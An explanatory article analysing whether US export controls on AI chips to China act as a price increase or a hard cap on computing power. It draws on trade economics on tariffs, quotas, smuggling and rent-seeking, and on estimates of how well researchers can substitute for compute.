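# Chip Export Controls as a Price Increase or a Hard Cap on Computing Power

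## What are the two models of denying a country computing power?

Export controls on AI chips are government rules that ban foreign sales of the processors used to train and run AI systems, or require a licence for them. The United States has applied such rules to China since October 2022, to leave Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise buy. There are two models of how the controls do this. In the first, they create a price wedge, a gap between what restricted and unrestricted buyers pay for a unit of computing power. In the second, they impose a quantity ceiling, an amount of computing power that a restricted buyer cannot exceed in a given period, whatever it offers to pay. A rich developer, or one that a state is willing to subsidise, could therefore overcome the controls by spending more under the first model but not under the second.

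### Chips, clusters and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for games. AI work consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that a GPU suits this better than an ordinary processor because it does many of the multiplications in parallel. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, and other AI chips are usually compared with its H100, released in 2022.

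High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is worth controlling in its own right, because a fast processor is wasted if it has to wait for data. HBM is stacked memory mounted right beside the processor to supply that data quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double.

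Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, commonly eight to a server. A cluster is many such chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between the chips, both inside a server and across the data centre. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results at every step and can't start the next step until the exchange is finished, so slow links leave expensive chips idle.

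Computing work is measured in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can do per second. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and an H100 runs at about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 25,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of its rated speed does about 8 × 10^25 operations. For comparison, American regulators proposed export controls in January 2025 on certain models above a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

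A chip's rated speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes, because it handles shorter, less precise numbers faster. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, rates each H100 at four petaflops. The chip reaches that speed only with 8-bit numbers and a shortcut for tables in which half the entries are zero. At that speed, the 2.21 million H100s that Harithas projected for the leading American laboratories at the end of 2024 come to 8,840 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). In 16-bit arithmetic without the shortcut, the same chips come to roughly 2,200 exaflops.

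Analysts solve part of the problem with the H100-equivalent, a unit that expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same processing power. The H20, a chip that Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed, so nearly seven H20s make one H100-equivalent. But the unit doesn't account for memory, and the H20's memory is better than the H100's.

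The effect of a chip shortage also depends on what a developer uses the chips for. To train a model, a cluster of chips spends weeks or months adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. This is easiest to do in one place. Running the finished model to answer requests, which engineers call inference, can be spread over many separate servers. A shortage of large clusters therefore hurts training first, while a shortage of chips overall hurts both and may leave a developer with a good model but too few chips to serve its customers. Training and inference have become harder to separate in recent years, because in the later stages of training a model now attempts a great many problems and learns from the results, and generating those attempts is itself inference.

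More computing power tends to yield more capable models because it lets a developer train a larger network on more data, and a model's errors fall in a fairly regular way as both grow. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a tenfold increase in computing work cut a language model's prediction error by about a tenth. Small reductions in error have accompanied large gains in what models can do, such as writing working programs. Going from 1,000 chips to 10,000 yields about the same reduction as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Better algorithms can replace some of this computing power. Effective compute therefore measures the useful computing work a developer obtains after allowing for chip quality, idle time and the efficiency of its algorithms.

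Developers have bought more chips as well as better ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every 6 to 10 months, much faster than chips improve. If training runs don't get longer, the number of chips in a leading cluster has to double every nine months to two years. CSIS gives similar figures. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs to train and that the Memphis cluster of Elon Musk's xAI has about 100,000, and it expects a single leading model to need millions by 2030. A limit that hardly matters for a cluster of one size may be decisive for the next size up.

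### US controls from October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has written most of the rules. The entries up to the summer of 2025 are based on the Congressional Research Service's account.

- In October 2022 the bureau required licences for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making such chips.
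- In October 2023 it extended the requirement to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China by slowing the links between chips, and to sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.
- In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and further chipmaking tools.
- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with volume caps, or legal limits on how many chips may go to a buyer or country, for most of the world.
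- In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and required a licence for the H20.
- In the summer of 2025 it let H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- In December 2025, as the law firm Pillsbury reports, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, for a 25% fee to the US government.
- On January 14, 2026 a presidential proclamation put a 25% duty on imports into the United States of a similar class of chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), another law firm's summary.
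- A day later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened H200-class chips to case-by-case approval, with shipments of each product to China held to half of its shipments to American customers.
- In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sellers still need a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries, wherever these are.
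- On November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out, the bureau began to require licences for chips bound for data centres that give Chinese companies significant remote access, meaning the rented use of chips that stand in another country.

This list includes outright refusals, fees and numerical limits, which do not all affect a buyer in the same way.

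### One billion dollars under each model

Suppose a developer has $1 billion to spend on a cluster, and an unrestricted buyer pays $40,000 for each H100-equivalent, including its share of the server, the network and the building. The prices here are illustrative. Without controls, the developer gets 25,000 H100-equivalents.

With a wedge of $40,000, the developer pays $80,000 for what others get for $40,000. The extra might be a smuggler's margin, a government fee, or the expense of making do with weaker chips. The developer's $1 billion now buys 12,500 instead of 25,000. That is a serious loss, but the developer can get back to 25,000 by spending $2 billion. Under a wedge, doubling the budget always doubles the cluster, so a rich enough buyer can build one of any size.

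Under a ceiling of 10,000 chips, by contrast, the developer buys all 10,000 for $400 million and has $600 million left that it can't spend on chips. A second billion dollars wouldn't buy it any more. The developer can use the money to hire researchers, who may find better algorithms, or it can wait, since the ceiling applies to a set period and next year it can buy another 10,000 chips to add to this year's.

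A ceiling may also limit the size of a cluster rather than the number of chips. A developer might own 25,000 chips spread across several sites but be unable to connect more than 10,000 of them for one job, because it cannot get the network equipment or enough electricity at one site.

Both cases are extremes. Between them is a market where the price rises ever more steeply as buyers seek more chips. One would expect this under export controls, since buyers use up the cheap and easy sources first and then turn to more expensive ones. Economists measure how supply responds to price by its elasticity, the percentage rise in quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent. Suppose that 10,000 H100-equivalents are on offer at $40,000 each and that the elasticity is one quarter. The developer's $1 billion then buys about 12,000 of them at about $83,000 each. The table shows how many H100-equivalents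 the developer gets as its budget grows.

| Budget | No controls | Wedge of $40,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Steeply rising supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 25,000 | 12,500 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| $2 billion | 50,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 13,800 |
| $4 billion | 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 15,800 |

The two models are the extreme cases of a supply that rises with price. If the elasticity of supply is very high, a slightly better offer brings out as many chips as the buyer wants, and the developer faces a wedge. If it is zero, no offer brings out more chips, and the developer faces a ceiling. With an elasticity of one quarter, the developer is much nearer to the ceiling. Each doubling of its budget adds only 15% to the cluster, and with a budget of $4 billion it pays about $250,000 per unit.

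In the top row of the table, where the budget is $1 billion, the three restricted clusters are similar in size, so an observer could not tell from the cluster alone which restriction had produced it. The clusters differ noticeably in size only at larger budgets. A single high price or a single small cluster in China is therefore weak evidence for either model.

The example also treats the developer as the only buyer in its country. If it had domestic rivals, it could outbid them for a larger share of the fixed national supply. For the developer, the controls would then work like a price increase, even though the country as a whole got no more chips. Some of the disagreement over the controls may arise because one side is thinking about companies and the other about countries.

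### Who reasons in which way

Few people who write about the controls say which model they have in mind, and some use both. Harithas, writing for CSIS, describes the goal of the controls as raising the barriers to entry, which fits the price model. In the near term, he expects China to combine smuggled chips, chips modified for its market and domestically made ones, and to concentrate enough of them to match the largest American clusters. But he also predicts that this approach will fail once a single model requires millions of GPUs, which implies a hard cap. The two views are consistent if the cost of each additional chip rises steeply as China acquires more.

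The best-known public dispute is about timing. The International Center for Law & Economics' short policy brief, *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, contrasts the views of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Amodei favours strong controls and has predicted very powerful AI as early as 2026 or 2027. Thompson doubts that the controls can work for long if such systems take a decade or more, because China could build its own chip industry in the meantime. This disagreement is closely related to the distinction between a wedge and a ceiling, though the brief does not draw that connection. Chip factories take years to build and equip, so spending more may barely increase supply within two years, but over ten years it can pay for new factories. Someone who expects very powerful AI soon therefore has reason to think of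 the controls as a ceiling, while to someone who expects it later they look more like a cost, and perhaps a temporary one.

Engineers who compare chips tend to assume the price-increase model without saying so. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recent changes in US policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Such a gap works like a higher price if the buyer can make up for weaker chips by ordering more and connecting them. If the number of chips is also limited, the comparison leaves out that limit, which matters most.

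American policy has followed both models, at times within weeks of each other. The December 2025 decision raised the price of access to the H200 with a 25% fee, and the January 2026 rule that carried it out also limits how many of the chips can be exported.

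## When do a price increase and a quantity cap have the same effect?

In ordinary trade, a tariff is a tax on imports, and a quota is a legal limit on their quantity. In 1965 the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati showed that, under certain conditions, for every quota there is a tariff that leads to the same imports at the same price.

A price increase and a quantity cap have the same effect when the market is competitive, so that no buyer or seller can set the price alone, and the government knows supply and demand when it makes the rule. Lake and Linask (2015) describe this result in *The Near-Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas*. If a quota is set at the amount of imports a tariff allows, it will open a gap between the domestic and foreign price equal to the original tariff. Economists call this gap the implicit tariff. In the chip case, it is the price wedge that a cap causes.

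A tariff fixes the price and lets buyers decide how much to buy, while a quota fixes the quantity and lets buyers bid up the price. Both leave the market at a point on the same demand curve, and as long as that curve doesn't shift, either policy can reach any point on it.

American controls restrict exports, whereas this theory is mostly about imports. The difference doesn't affect the number of chips in China or their price there, but it does affect who collects the money. The purpose also differs, since a country that restricts imports usually wants to protect its own producers, while the United States wants Chinese developers to have less computing power. Much of the trade literature compares measures by their cost to the importing country. For chips, it is more useful to compare how many each measure lets through.

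### The same 500,000 chips under a charge and under a cap

As an illustration, suppose that an AI chip costs $30,000 on the world market and that Chinese buyers' yearly demand is Q = A/P, where Q is the number of chips they buy, P is the price in units of $30,000, and A is 1 million. At the world price, P is 1 and they buy 1 million chips. With this demand curve, they spend $30 billion a year whatever a chip costs.

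If the US government puts a 100% charge on each chip, P rises to 2, or $60,000, and buyers purchase 500,000 chips. The government collects $30,000 per chip, or $15 billion in total.

Suppose the government instead caps sales at 500,000 chips. Buyers wanted a million at the old price, so they bid the price up until demand falls to 500,000, which again happens at $60,000. This is the shadow price of a chip, meaning what a buyer held to a fixed quantity would pay for one more. Anyone who can obtain chips at $30,000 and sell them in China at $60,000 gains $30,000 on each, or $15 billion on all 500,000. This gain is the quota rent, the profit that goes to whoever is allowed to sell, or manages to sell, a capped good at the higher price the cap creates. For any cap K below A, the price in China is A/K × $30,000 and the rent is (A − K) × $30,000.

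So far the two measures differ only in who gets the $15 billion. Under the charge it goes to the US Treasury, while under the cap it goes to anyone who can buy at the low price and resell at the high one, as the textbook section *7.11 Administration of an Import Quota* explains for quotas in general. With chips this could be Nvidia, a licensed dealer, a smuggler, or a Chinese company that receives an allocation at the list price. The Chinese company would pay only $30,000 per chip, but its shadow price would still be $60,000, so its invoices alone would not show the wedge.

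### Growing demand

If Chinese demand doubles, A becomes 2 million. Under the charge, the price stays at $60,000 and buyers now take 1 million chips. Under the cap, the number of chips stays at 500,000, so the price rises to $120,000, four times the world level, and the quota rent triples to $45 billion. Either way, Chinese buyers' annual spending rises from $30 billion to $60 billion, but the extra $30 billion buys half a million more chips under the charge and none under the cap.

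Economists in the early debate concluded that tariffs and quotas are equivalent under competition and that only monopoly breaks the equivalence. Kreinin (1970), in *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas*, called this misleading because economists had analyzed only a single moment. Once demand can change, tariffs and quotas give different results even in a perfectly competitive market.

Besides a change in demand, the table shows what happens if the world price of a chip halves, or if Chinese manufacturers begin to supply 500,000 equally good chips a year. Each change starts from the original position.

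| Change | Charge of 100% | Cap of 500,000 imported chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 chips at $60,000 | 500,000 chips at $60,000 |
| Chinese demand doubles | 1 million at $60,000 | 500,000 at $120,000 |
| World price halves | 1 million at $30,000 | 500,000 at $60,000 |
| Chinese makers supply 500,000 | 500,000 at $60,000, none of them imported | 1 million at $30,000, half of them imported |

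The last row shows the opposite result, with the charge restricting the total more than the cap does. Under the charge, Chinese-made chips replace imported ones and the total stays the same. Under the cap, they add to imports, and the price falls back to the world level. Another section of the same textbook, *7.15 The Choice between Import Tariffs and Quotas*, gives the general rule that a quota restricts more when imports would otherwise grow, and a tariff restricts more when they would otherwise shrink.

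According to estimates that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite, the computing demand of large AI models doubles in less than a year, and the price of a given amount of computing keeps falling as chips improve. Both changes make a fixed cap more restrictive than a charge that initially had the same effect, though better chips meet part of the extra demand. Chinese production weakens the cap, but only to the extent that domestic chips can do the same jobs.

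A cap can also be set as a ratio. The January 2026 rule caps shipments to China at half of what American customers receive. If American shipments and Chinese demand double together, the cap in the example rises from 500,000 to 1 million, the price stays at $60,000, and the cap and the charge have the same effect again. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), an AI Frontiers commentary, recommends that policymakers manage a similar relative quantity, America's lead over China in total computing power. A cap defined as a ratio protects a proportional lead but doesn't stop China's total from growing.

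The figure of 1 million chips under the charge also depends on Nvidia being able to supply another half a million at $30,000 each, which was doubtful in 2026. The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia expected orders of $500 billion for its two newest chip families over 2025 and 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later forecast sales of at least $1 trillion through 2027 and still expected supply to fall short of demand. If the factories can't produce more, extra Chinese orders raise the price for everyone or lengthen the queue, and China gets fewer chips under the charge than the simple calculation suggests. American rules also limit quantity, because officials must refuse a licence, whatever fee the buyer would pay, if they judge that the order would divert chips from US customers.

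### Uncertain demand and unpredictable rules

A government that sets a charge or a cap does not know next year's demand. Suppose A is equally likely to be 400,000 or 1.6 million, for an average of 1 million. Under the 100% charge, Chinese buyers get 200,000 chips if demand is weak and 800,000 if it is strong, at $60,000 each in both cases. Under the cap of 500,000, weak demand stays below the limit, so buyers take 400,000 chips at the ordinary price of $30,000. If demand is strong, they get 500,000 chips at $96,000 each.

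The cap therefore lets through twice as many chips as the charge when demand is weak, and far fewer when demand is strong. It keeps the quantity within a narrow range and lets the price swing, while the charge does the reverse. Which one a government should prefer depends on which mistake would do it more harm. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this question in 1974.

In *A welfare analysis of tariffs and equivalent quotas under demand uncertainty*, Chen, Chang and Chiou (2011) calculate when a quota stops limiting imports in a market with one domestic and one foreign firm. The government sets the quota equal to the imports it expects under a given tariff, and the firms learn actual demand only afterwards. The quota still limits imports if demand is slightly weaker than expected. If demand is so weak that the price buyers would pay for a given quantity falls short of expectations by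 more than twice the tariff, the quota has no effect and the result is free trade. The factor of two depends on the paper's assumptions about how the firms compete, but even without those assumptions, a quota can limit imports in one year and have no effect in the next.

The export rules are themselves another source of uncertainty. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy inconsistent because Congress pushed to tighten the controls through a new law, the Chip Security Act, while the Trump administration was easing them. A Chinese buyer who fears a ban next year has a reason to stock up now. Under a charge, this stockpiling would increase the number of chips sold. Under a cap, it would raise the price, so markups in China could jump even if the rules still allowed the same number of chips.

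### Sellers with market power

The example assumed that dealers could buy chips at $30,000 and keep the difference. But Nvidia has few competitors and no obvious reason to leave $15 billion to its dealers. *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (Krishna 1989) examines what happens when a single foreign company supplies a good under a quota, and finds that the import licences might well be worth nothing. At the time, proposals in Washington to auction import licences were predicted to raise up to $7 billion a year for the Treasury.

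Under the cap of 500,000, a dealer with a licence can resell a chip in China for $60,000 and will pay the manufacturer up to that amount. A manufacturer without rivals can therefore raise its price to $60,000. The licence then has no value, because its holder buys and resells at the same price. The cap still binds and buyers still pay $60,000, but the rent now goes to the manufacturer instead of the licence holder.

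If the manufacturer can charge each country its own price, it responds to any binding quota by raising its price in the restricted market until import licences are worthless. If goods can flow between countries, it has to charge one price everywhere, and a higher price loses it customers elsewhere. Krishna showed that it often still raises the price enough to make licences worthless. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by one percent, and let the restricted market be r times the size of the rest of the world. Licences stay worthless until the cap falls below ((ε − 1 − r)/(ε − 1))^ε of unrestricted sales. With an elasticity of three and two markets of equal size, that share is one eighth. If the restricted market is only a quarter the size of the rest, it is about two thirds.

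Nvidia is closer to the case of separate prices. It has designed products specifically for China, and American law forbids dealers from bringing in controlled products from elsewhere. Its market power should therefore shift the rent from dealers to Nvidia and shrink dealers' markup, even where a cap binds tightly. Nvidia's price in China would still differ from its price elsewhere, but the gap would look like a commercial decision. If Nvidia had to charge one price worldwide, a moderately tight cap would raise that price for everyone and leave no gap between countries. Krishna did not expect real licences to be completely worthless, because when demand is uncertain a licence always has some chance of being profitable.

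Economists have disagreed over whether a foreign monopoly breaks the equivalence. A literature survey by Chen and colleagues credits Hirofumi Shibata with showing in 1968 that it survives if domestic producers compete. In his reply that year, *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* (1968), Bhagwati accepts that some tariff would produce the same imports as the quota. But the gap between the domestic price and the import price can't be used to find that tariff, because the gap is zero under the quota and the matching tariff is higher. Where a single domestic company controls importing, the gap instead overstates the matching tariff. If the Chinese state ever channelled chip purchases through one buyer, markups inside China would overstate the effect of American rules.

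Bhagwati's original exception was a domestic monopoly in the importing country. Under a 100% charge, a dominant Chinese chipmaker could not sell a chip as good as an imported one for more than $60,000, because customers would import instead. Under a cap, customers cannot import more once the 500,000 imported chips sell out, so the chipmaker can hold back output and raise its price. A cap then leaves China with fewer chips than a charge that allows the same imports, which offsets some of the gain from domestic production in the table's last row. The size of the offset depends on whether Chinese chipmakers compete with each other and whether the government presses them to expand.

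### Contests for the quota rent

Fifteen billion dollars gives firms a reason to compete for licences, and Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) added the cost of that competition to the comparison. Krueger agreed that a tariff and a quota are equivalent, apart from who receives the income, as long as nobody spends anything to obtain licences. In practice people do, and what they spend it on depends on how officials allocate the licences. If each factory gets licences in proportion to its capacity, owners build capacity they don't need. If officials decide case by case, firms pay for travel to the capital and hire officials' relatives, and some pay bribes.

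Krueger estimated that import licences alone created rents of over 10 billion rupees in India in 1964, out of total rents worth 7.3% of national income. The estimate for import licences in Turkey in 1968 was about 15% of national output. Krueger argued that people would compete for such rents until the effort had used up their whole value.

Lake and Linask give a formula for how much effort to expect. If n identical firms compete and each one's share of the licences equals its share of the total effort, together they spend (n − 1)/n of the rent. Ten firms would spend 90% of it, or $13.5 billion under the original cap and $40.5 billion after demand doubles. The same formula applies to tariff revenue, because firms lobby for a share of that too. With an ordinary import tariff, this narrows the difference between the two measures, but in the chip case the US Treasury holds the revenue, and Chinese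 companies can't easily get any of it back.

Competition for a capped supply of chips does not change the legal quantity, but it raises the cost of getting them. A Chinese developer might pay for intermediaries or for a data centre that exists mainly to qualify for an allocation. American sellers have a reason to spend money lobbying Washington for licences and a higher cap. Growing demand makes this worse because, as Krueger pointed out, a constant quantity of imports becomes more valuable as the economy grows. Scarce substitutes also make it worse, because the rent is bigger when buyers cut back less in response to a price rise.

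The number of middlemen also matters. *Trade Policy with Heterogeneous Traders* (Krishna and Tan, 2007) models an import business in which each trader pays a fixed cost to enter and then finds a supplier at an unpredictable price. A new quota first leaves too many traders competing for too few goods, so licences are expensive. As some traders leave, the licences lose some but not all of their value. The price to final buyers does not change during this adjustment. A falling margin among chip dealers could have the same cause, so it would not show whether chips were becoming easier for developers to get.

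### Smuggling

Smuggling can give a cap the same effect on buyers as a price increase. In the case where demand has doubled, the cap of 500,000 chips has pushed the price to $120,000. If smugglers can bring in unlimited chips at an extra cost of $30,000 each, for bribes, detours and the risk of arrest, they will keep doing so until the price in China falls to $60,000. The market then settles at 1 million chips, half of them smuggled, which is the same price and quantity as under the 100% charge.

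If, however, smugglers can supply no more than 100,000 chips at any price, Chinese buyers get 600,000 chips at $100,000 each, and the limit on supply is higher but still fixed. If each $30,000 of markup instead draws in another 100,000 smuggled chips, buyers get about 690,000 at roughly $87,000 each. Smuggling therefore makes a cap act more like a price increase, and how much more depends on how fast smugglers' costs rise with volume.

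Growing demand encourages smuggling less under a charge than under a cap. In *Monopoly Power in Domestic Production, Smuggling, and the Non-Equivalence* (Larue 1995), smuggling begins only once the gap between domestic and world prices is wide enough. A 100% charge on a $30,000 chip keeps that gap at $30,000 however much demand grows, so unprofitable smuggling stays unprofitable unless it gets cheaper. Under a cap, the gap widens as demand grows and eventually covers the smugglers' costs.

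*The economics of compute export controls* (Hwang, 2026) applies the argument to the H200 decision. Tom Hwang, an economist in the Canadian government, supports adding a charge to the controls because it reduces the profit that funds smuggling. But Hwang thinks a 25% charge is far too low, because buyers in restricted markets will pay several times the normal price. The charge reduces smuggling profit only if licensed sales grow enough to lower the Chinese price. If the cap stays the same, the charge takes money from licensed sellers without reducing smugglers' profit.

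The standard advice to replace quotas with tariffs can also fail when there is smuggling. *Smuggling and Bhagwati's Non-Equivalence Between Tariffs and Quotas* (2002) finds that switching to a percentage tariff can leave the importing country worse off even when illegal imports are quite small, whereas switching to a fixed tariff per unit always helps it. This ranking doesn't directly apply to the United States' choice, because the United States is trying to limit what the importing country gets. The form of the charge still matters, because a percentage fee shrinks as chips get cheaper, unlike a fixed fee per chip.

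### What a markup of 100% could mean

A charge and a cap may also apply at once, as they do to the H200. Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* describes the H200 terms as part of a more transactional policy. In the example, a 25% charge on its own would reduce purchases from 1 million chips to 800,000. If the cap is above 800,000, only the charge has an effect. If the cap is 500,000, the price is $60,000 with or without the charge, which only moves $7,500 per chip from the holder of the rent to the Treasury. A cap of 1 million would start to limit purchases once demand had grown by more than a quarter, and the unchanged rule would then act as a ceiling instead of a price increase.

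Suppose a researcher finds that AI chips cost twice as much in China as elsewhere. That could result from a 100% charge, a cap of 500,000 chips with the original demand, a cap of 1 million with twice the demand, or smugglers who need $30,000 per chip and can bring in any number. The markup is the same in all these cases, but a rich developer's prospects differ enormously between them. A markup of zero is also ambiguous, because it fits a market without restrictions, a cap that nobody has reached, and a tight cap whose rent Nvidia has absorbed.

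Tracking price and quantity together as demand changes gives better evidence of whether a control acts as a charge or a cap. When demand grows, the number of chips rises and the markup stays level under a charge, while under a cap the number stays level and the markup rises. But it is hard to know how much demand has grown and how many chips came in unrecorded. A reader of Hwang's post objected that outsiders know very little about which Chinese companies rent which chips, how readily they substitute one input for another, or how much smugglers carry.

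## When can no amount of money make up for missing chips?

Money fails to make up for missing chips only when two conditions both hold. First, spending more must not get a developer any more chips, from any source, within the period that matters. Second, the other things money can buy, such as researchers, data or longer training runs, must be poor substitutes for chips. If only the first condition holds, the developer may still be able to build better AI with the chips it has by spending on these other things.

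### When supply stops responding to price

Let B be a developer's budget, p the price that unrestricted buyers pay for a unit of computing power, and w the wedge as a fraction of p. Under a pure wedge the developer gets

compute = B/(p(1 + w)).

Under a pure ceiling, with Qmax as the most it can obtain in the period, it gets

compute = min(B/p, Qmax),

which means the smaller of the two amounts. Here money stops helping once the budget reaches p × Qmax. The wedge formula has no such point.

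Between these extremes, the supply elasticity ε determines how many more chips a larger budget buys. When the price rises by 1%, ε percent more chips come onto the market, and the buyer's bill rises by about 1 + ε percent because it buys more chips and pays more for each. A budget that is 1% larger therefore buys only ε/(1 + ε) percent more chips. To double its chips, the developer has to multiply its budget by 2^((1 + ε)/ε), which is 4 if the elasticity is one, 32 if it is a quarter, and about two million if it is 0.05. No state could afford a doubling at 0.05, so money can fail to make up for missing chips even when the elasticity is above zero.

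Export controls set a hard cap only if no source can keep supplying more chips as the price rises. A Chinese developer might buy licensed, smuggled or Chinese-made chips, or rent chips abroad. The price elasticity of total supply is the average of these sources' elasticities, weighted by how much each supplies. Suppose 900,000 of a million chips a year come from sources that don't respond to price, and 100,000 from one with an elasticity of 2. The overall elasticity is only 0.2, which looks much like a hard cap. But if the price doubles, the responsive source supplies 400,000 chips, and if it quadruples, 1.6 million, more than all the others together. One small source that can keep growing is therefore enough to make the controls act as a price increase instead. Remote access to chips abroad could have become such a source before the November 2026 rule.

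The time available matters as much as the source of the chips. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, so a budget increase today can't produce one by next spring. Over a longer period Chinese chipmakers can expand, but money can't solve all their problems. According to the Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, the most advanced production process at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC costs 40 to 50% more than that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC. A subsidy can cover that difference, but the article also describes shortages of components, which a subsidy can't fix until somebody is able and willing to sell them. Chinese output is still small. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.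 Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, which argues for looser controls, makes much the same point about timing as Ben Thompson.

### How well other inputs replace chips

Economists describe substitution with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. The usual choice has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on chips (C) and on researchers' effort (L), output is

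Y = (½C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. One unit of each input gives one unit of output whatever σ is. If a ceiling holds chips at 1 and the developer spends its spare money on a hundred times as much research effort, output rises to about 30 when σ is 2, to 10 when σ is 1, and to 1.98 when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however many researchers the developer hires.

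The table adds some intermediate values and shows how many times more research effort a developer needs to regain its old output after losing nine tenths of its chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the researchers | Highest possible output | Researchers needed after a tenfold loss of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | no limit | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 10 | no limit | 10 times |
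| 5/6 | 6 | 32 | 81 times |
| 0.61 | 2.7 | 3.0 | no number is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | no number is enough |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

If the elasticity σ is below one, output can't exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the amount of chips. With σ at 0.5, a developer that loses 40% of its chips can restore its original output by tripling its research effort, but if it loses half, no amount of research effort can do so. So whether money can compensate depends on the size of the shortage as well as on σ.

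The theoretical maximum can also make the limit look looser than it is. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the equivalent of σ = 5/6 and finds that an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress in AI software about 30 times. In the equal-weights formula with that σ, getting even halfway to the maximum takes roughly 14,000 times the original research effort, so a developer would run out of money and people long before coming near it.

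Giving chips and researchers equal weight is a convenient assumption. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimate that computing power makes up about two thirds of the cost of research at a leading AI company. With that weight on chips and σ at 1, having 100 times as many researchers multiplies output by 4.6 instead of 10, and making up for a tenfold loss of chips takes 100 times as many researchers instead of 10 times as many.

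### What the estimates show

For some time researchers assumed a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) set it to one and tested how much its results depended on that choice. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first attempt to measure it at leading AI companies, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own improvement without more chips, which also depends on σ.

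Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ percent more computing power per researcher. They therefore compared the ratio of research computing power to staff with the ratio of wages to GPU rental prices.

The estimate of σ using raw computing power was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Computing power had become far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had increased their use of it more than proportionally. On this estimate, a developer short of chips could make up for most of the shortage by hiring more staff.

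Whitfill and Wu then counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the bottom row of the table. The intuition is that models grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so the cost of each large experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still paid for these experiments, which suggests that extra researchers could not replace them.

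The two results imply opposite conclusions about export controls, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was one third of training computing power for every company in every year, a ratio from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This is a serious problem for the version with large experiments, because it amounts to assuming that the number of such experiments never changed. Staff numbers include people outside research, many of the wage figures come from job postings and similar sources, and the data on which chips each company used are partly guesswork.

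The high estimate also has a weakness, because if raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, and it changed it greatly. Limiting the sample to 2020 and later lowers the estimate to 1.49, and calculating the price of computing power another way lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the 0.89 result as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below one means that output again has a limit. With equal weights, however, that limit would be more than 300 times the starting output, which is too high to matter much in practice.

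Newer work had not settled the matter by late 2026. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83 based mainly on studies of how machines replace workers in the wider economy. Ho and Whitfill instead propose an experiment in which a company would give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare what they discover.

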